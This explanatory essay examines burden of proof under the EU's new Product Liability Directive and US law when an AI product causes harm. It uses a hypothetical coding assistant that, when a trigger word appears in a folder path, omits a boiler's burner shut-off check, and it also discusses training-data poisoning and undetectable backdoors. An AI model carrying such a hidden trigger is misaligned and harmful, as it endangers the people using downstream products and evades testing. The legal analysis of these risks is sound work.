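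## Who has to prove the cause when a model does harm?

METR could finish its report on the Hugging Face incident without explaining how training had produced the agents' behaviour. But a court has to decide for one side even when nobody can explain what happened, and the burden of proof determines which side loses.

The outcome also depends on how much proof the court requires. Suppose 100 people bring similar claims, each with a 67% probability that a product caused the harm. If the court requires 90%, all 100 lose, including about 67 whose claims are justified. If it requires anything above 50%, all 100 win, including about 33 whose harm had another cause. Lawmakers have to choose between these mistakes, and the European Union has just changed its choice for software.

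### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without showing that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text agreed before publication, now counts software as a product. Under the preamble, this includes AI systems and software used over the internet, but source code alone is treated as information. Open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A company that sold a service based on a hobbyist's backdoored model would therefore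 probably be the one to pay for the harm.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Data leaks and purely financial losses don't count. Hugging Face could not have claimed for the July intrusion, and neither could a developer if a backdoored agent had only copied their passwords.

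The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December". Because the old law continued only for products from before that day, neither law would have covered a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. A substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules.

A directive binds governments, and people generally can't rely on it against a private company until their country has passed its own law. Less than four months before the deadline of 9 December, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had passed theirs (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill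 to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a blog post for small businesses. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, reported on the same date that Ireland had not published a draft.

### A missing safety check

In a hypothetical case, a company makes gas boilers for homes. One of its programmers uses another company's coding assistant to write the routine that controls the hot water. When the path of the project folder contains a certain word, the assistant often leaves out the check that turns off the burner at 60 °C. Neither company knows this. The boiler goes on sale in 2027, and its water scalds a customer, Anna, in the shower.

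Anna's easier claim is against the boiler maker, and it doesn't require her to mention the coding assistant. If she shows that an obvious malfunction sent scalding water through her shower, the court must presume that the boiler was defective. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

If the boiler maker has gone bankrupt, she may have to sue the assistant's producer instead. She doesn't need to have been its customer, because the Directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product. But the harm came through another company's boiler, and courts have not yet ruled on how far the new law covers such indirect harm.

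She first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Article 9 then requires the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She might ask for the log of the programmer's session, the exact version of the model and the results of safety tests. The producer may also have to compile new documents for her. A demand for all the training data would be harder to justify, because the court has to protect trade secrets and prevent unfocused searches.

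If the producer disobeys the order, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. This gives the producer a reason to cooperate, but the Directive doesn't require anyone to keep a training record, and Anna would have little chance of spotting a forged one.

German courts can also order disclosure from outsiders, such as suppliers, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. But outsiders may withhold trade secrets, and their refusal to disclose doesn't create a presumption against the producer.

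Suppose Anna's expert gets access to the right version of the assistant and runs the programmer's request 100 times with the word in the path and 100 times with a different word. The check is missing 30 times with the word and 10 times without it. If the word never prevents this mistake, the probability that it caused a particular missing check in the runs with the word is (30 − 10)/30, or about 67%. (The same calculation with CrowdStrike's figures for R1, 27.2% and 19%, gives about 30%.) The producer could say that the other 10 mistakes are the kind any assistant makes and programmers should catch.

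In many EU countries, 67% would not be enough, because civil courts there require a high degree of probability. Article 10(4) lowers the requirement for a claimant who faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The preamble mentions machine learning and cases where the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Anna has to argue that the difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them.

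| What Anna has to show | Without the presumption | With the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | The scald, to the national standard | The same |
| Defect | That the assistant was defective, to the national standard | That it was likely to be defective |
| Causal link | That the defect led to the scald, to the national standard | That it was a likely cause |
| Why the assistant left out the check | Nothing | Nothing |

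The Directive doesn't define "likely". If it means more probable than not, Anna's 67% should be enough to link the defect to the missing check, but she also has to link the missing check to the scald. The producer might reply that an expert who can run 200 tests faces no excessive difficulty. Anna could answer that the tests show how often the assistant makes the mistake, not why it made this one. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed looser wording for this condition, which may conflict with the Directive.

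The last row of the table matters most to an investigator. Anna needs only something like the first of the four claims about cause, that a property of the input changes the assistant's behaviour. She doesn't have to find the responsible neurons, the training data or a culprit.

### How the producer can answer

The producer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might replay the logged request 1,000 times on the original version of the model and find the check in every output, which would put the rate of the mistake below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The log might show that the programmer deleted the check. An engineer might find that the boiler's temperature sensor had failed, so the check would not have helped.

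If the presumption stands, the producer can still try to prove one of the exemptions in Article 11. One covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the producer knew. The producer could cite the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but that proof covers special constructions built by whoever trains the model. Anyone who tried this word would soon have noticed the missing checks, so the dispute would be about whether a defect is discoverable when nobody had a reason to try the word.

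The result could depend on the country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products.

### When somebody else poisoned the data

If an outsider had put poisoned documents on the web and the producer had collected them for training, the producer would still owe Anna full compensation. Under Article 13, a third party's actions don't reduce a company's liability if a defect in its product also contributed to the damage. The producer also couldn't argue that the defect arose after release, because the model was released with it. Even if the poisoned data had arrived in a later update, Article 11(2) would rule out that argument for software under the producer's control.

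If an intruder instead altered the weights outside the producer's control, for example on an unauthorised download site, and the boiler maker used that copy, the producer could try to prove that the defect probably didn't exist in the version it released. A signed checksum from the day of release would be very useful evidence.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's model and sells the result counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect. This is much harder to prove for a fine-tuned model than for a boiler with a new pump, because fine-tuning may have changed every weight or, even with clean data, activated a dormant backdoor.

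After paying Anna, the producer may want its money back. Article 14 allows claims against other businesses that are liable for the same damage, but the anonymous author of a web page isn't such a business. A company that sold the training data might not qualify either, since the preamble doesn't treat information as a product. Under ordinary national law, the producer would usually have to prove that the supplier's documents caused the behaviour, so the producer, instead of Anna, has to trace the behaviour to its data.

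The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The directive would have created powers to obtain evidence and a presumption of causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission saw little chance of agreement among governments and formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

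### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

Much of this depends on whether anyone kept the logs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anna has three years to sue, so the logs could easily be gone by the time she does.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must investigate, but until they inform the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that fine-tuned the model to see whether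 the problem disappeared could break this rule.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Equivalent duties for machinery will move into separate rules, also due by August 2028, according to an independent guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

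Even then, the coding assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Programming isn't one of the listed fields, and the amended law's definition of a safety component excludes systems intended only for user assistance or automation. This weakens Anna's position. A court must presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act would require none here. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a provider may never hear about one faulty boiler.

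### The same claim in the United States

In the United States, Anna could sue the assistant's producer for negligence. She would have to prove that the producer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not", which is lower than the ordinary standard in many European countries. She could also generally demand more documents before the trial than she could there.

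But she would have to prove more about the cause. If she says the producer carelessly trained on unscreened web pages, she needs evidence that reasonable screening would have removed the harmful documents and that the assistant would then have included the safety check. That requires the third kind of causal claim, about training data, which she could avoid making in Europe. Her tests with the word in the path don't address that claim.

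Her expert also has to satisfy the judge. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal judges have considered whether a method has a known error rate. An expert who relied on Microsoft's scanner would have to explain that its developers had tried it on only 13 clean models.

Under strict product liability, Anna would not have to prove carelessness. But US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A jury may infer a defect from a failure that normally indicates one, but US law has no general equivalent of Article 10(4), so Anna would still have to prove causation.

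If someone poisoned the data, the producer could argue that this crime, rather than its own carelessness, legally caused the injury. That argument is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and researchers have published poisoning attacks for years.

### Should the burden move to the producer?

The main argument for easing the claimant's burden is that the producer knows more about the product. It may have checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, and unlike Anna, it can pay for a comparison model. Making the producer rebut a presumption also gives it a reason to keep good records, whereas it may benefit from poor ones if the claimant has to prove everything. The producer can also spread the cost of compensation through its prices or insurance, while Anna has to bear a serious injury alone.

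In *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, published by Mondaq, the law firm Jones Day warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof in practice. The firm writes for businesses that may face such claims, but its concern is reasonable. Natural backdoors are so common that an expert who searches long enough can probably find a strange trigger in almost any model. Courts could guard against this by asking for evidence that the trigger was present when the harm occurred.

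The producer may also be unable to explain its own model. Even OpenAI could not fully explain the Hugging Face incident, and a small company that bought its model from someone else would know far less. Under a presumption of causation, such a company may have to pay for harm that its product didn't cause, or buy insurance it can barely afford.

Article 10(4) is a compromise, because the claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. It is easiest to defend when the producer has the missing evidence or could obtain it by experiment. When neither side can find out what happened, the justification has to be that the company that sold the product should bear the risk.

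### Compensation without an accusation

Anna could win without the court finding that the assistant contained a planted backdoor. The presumption determines who pays when the cause remains uncertain, but it is not evidence of what happened in training. A rival company would therefore be wrong to cite the judgment as proof of sabotage.

Suppose a prosecutor accuses one of the producer's engineers of planting the rule. The prosecutor can't use Article 10, and has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the engineer did it deliberately. A probability of 67% might be enough for Anna to recover her medical costs, but if criminal courts convicted people on that basis, about a third of those they convicted would be innocent. If the court acquits the engineer, Anna can still keep her compensation, because her claim didn't depend on anyone's intentions.
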